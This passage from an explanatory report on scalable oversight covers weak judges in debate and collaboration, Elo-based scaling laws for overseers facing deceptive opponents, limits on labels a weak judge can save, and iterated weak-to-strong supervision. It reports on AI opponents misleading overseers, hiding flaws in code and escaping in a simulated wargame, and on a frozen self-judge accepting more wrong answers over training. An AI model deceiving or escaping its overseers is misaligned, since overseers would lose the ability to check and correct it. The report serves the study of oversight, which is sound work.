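| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Collaboration | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

With debate, the judges did no better than choosing at random between the two answers. Collaboration raised their accuracy by about 13 points on average. Accepting the better model's first answer would have raised it slightly more, but a judge may not know which model is better.

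Collaboration also leaves the judge little to decide, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases. The judge nearly always accepted their answer. The method therefore replaces the weak judge's opinion with the stronger models' opinion more than it improves the judge. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the judge rarely rejects it. The researchers assume that both models are honest, and they did not train on the verdicts. With somewhat stronger judges, debate worked slightly better than collaboration.

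### How oversight depends on the gap in capability

A student that tries to deceive its judge poses a harder problem. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled it as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

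With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If its rating is 400 points lower, it wins about 9% of the time.

Each model had a general rating, based on a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played overseer and opponent in each game. The relation between these ratings determines how much a capability gap matters. In the main debate test, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at misleading judges when they debated. In a game about hidden flaws in code, extra capability helped opponents more than overseers.

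The researchers then calculated the chance of success for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the overseer starts with a 300-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and both gain one point in the game for each point of general capability. Crossing a gap of 400 points in one step succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 64% of the time each, or 41% together. With three steps, the chance of success falls to 38%, because the extra step adds more risk of failure than the smaller gaps remove.

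The table gives the calculated success rates for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side of an argument | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5 |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4 |

The rates fall further for larger gaps, and they show that the same gap in general capability can matter much more on one task than on another. They don't give the chance that a self-improvement loop will succeed. They come from lines fitted to single games, and Engels and colleagues did not train a chain of models on one another's verdicts. An ordinary student is also not told to defeat its judge.

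### How many correct labels a weak judge can replace

Developers need some correct labels to find out whether a student has surpassed its judge. They can reduce the number by having the judge score many responses and using a small labelled sample to correct the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues proved that this method saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

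The share of correct labels that a judge saves is at most the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also 80% accurate. A judge that accepts every answer reaches that accuracy but saves no labels. In the best case, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The squared correlation is then 0.375, so developers still need at least 625 correct labels instead of 1,000.

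For a model with accuracy b above 50% and a judge that does better than chance, the general limit is

largest share saved = 1 − 1 ÷ (2b)

This approaches one half as b approaches 1. The result means that a weak judge can't take over most of the work of checking whether weak supervision succeeded. It doesn't limit how much the model can learn from the judge, because it concerns the effort needed to measure a model.

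### When weak supervision repeats

If a student can exceed its supervisor once, it could become the supervisor in the next round. Burns and colleagues tried this with models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. Using two intermediate models improved results on chess puzzles, where large differences in size had been the main obstacle. It helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences.

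Whether further rounds help depends on which errors remain. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%. If the student labels data for a fresh copy of itself, and each copy recovers half of the remaining gap, accuracy rises to 75% and then 77.5%. This requires each supervisor to make errors that the next student can average out or identify as wrong. If the student's remaining errors are systematic ones it has learned, the copy may stay at 70%. The copy may even learn these errors more easily than the original supervisor's, because they come from a model with the same internal features.

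A self-improvement loop adds a further difficulty because the student also writes the responses that the judge sees. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the examples were fixed, so a student's mistakes could not change what its supervisor labelled next. Simonds and colleagues had a model judge its own solutions to simple integrals, with the judge frozen. During training, the judge accepted a gradually rising share of the wrong answers, though the student still improved.

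Early errors can also remove the evidence needed to correct them. In the label refinement example, the original answer is right and the alternative wrong for 18% of prompts. A judge that errs on 30% of these pairs replaces a right answer with a wrong one for about 5% of all prompts. The first round still helps overall because it replaces many more wrong answers with right ones. But if the next student has learned the same mistake, both answers to those prompts will be wrong, and the judge will have no right answer to choose. Training a new student each round removes the errors in the old student's weights but not those in the examples.
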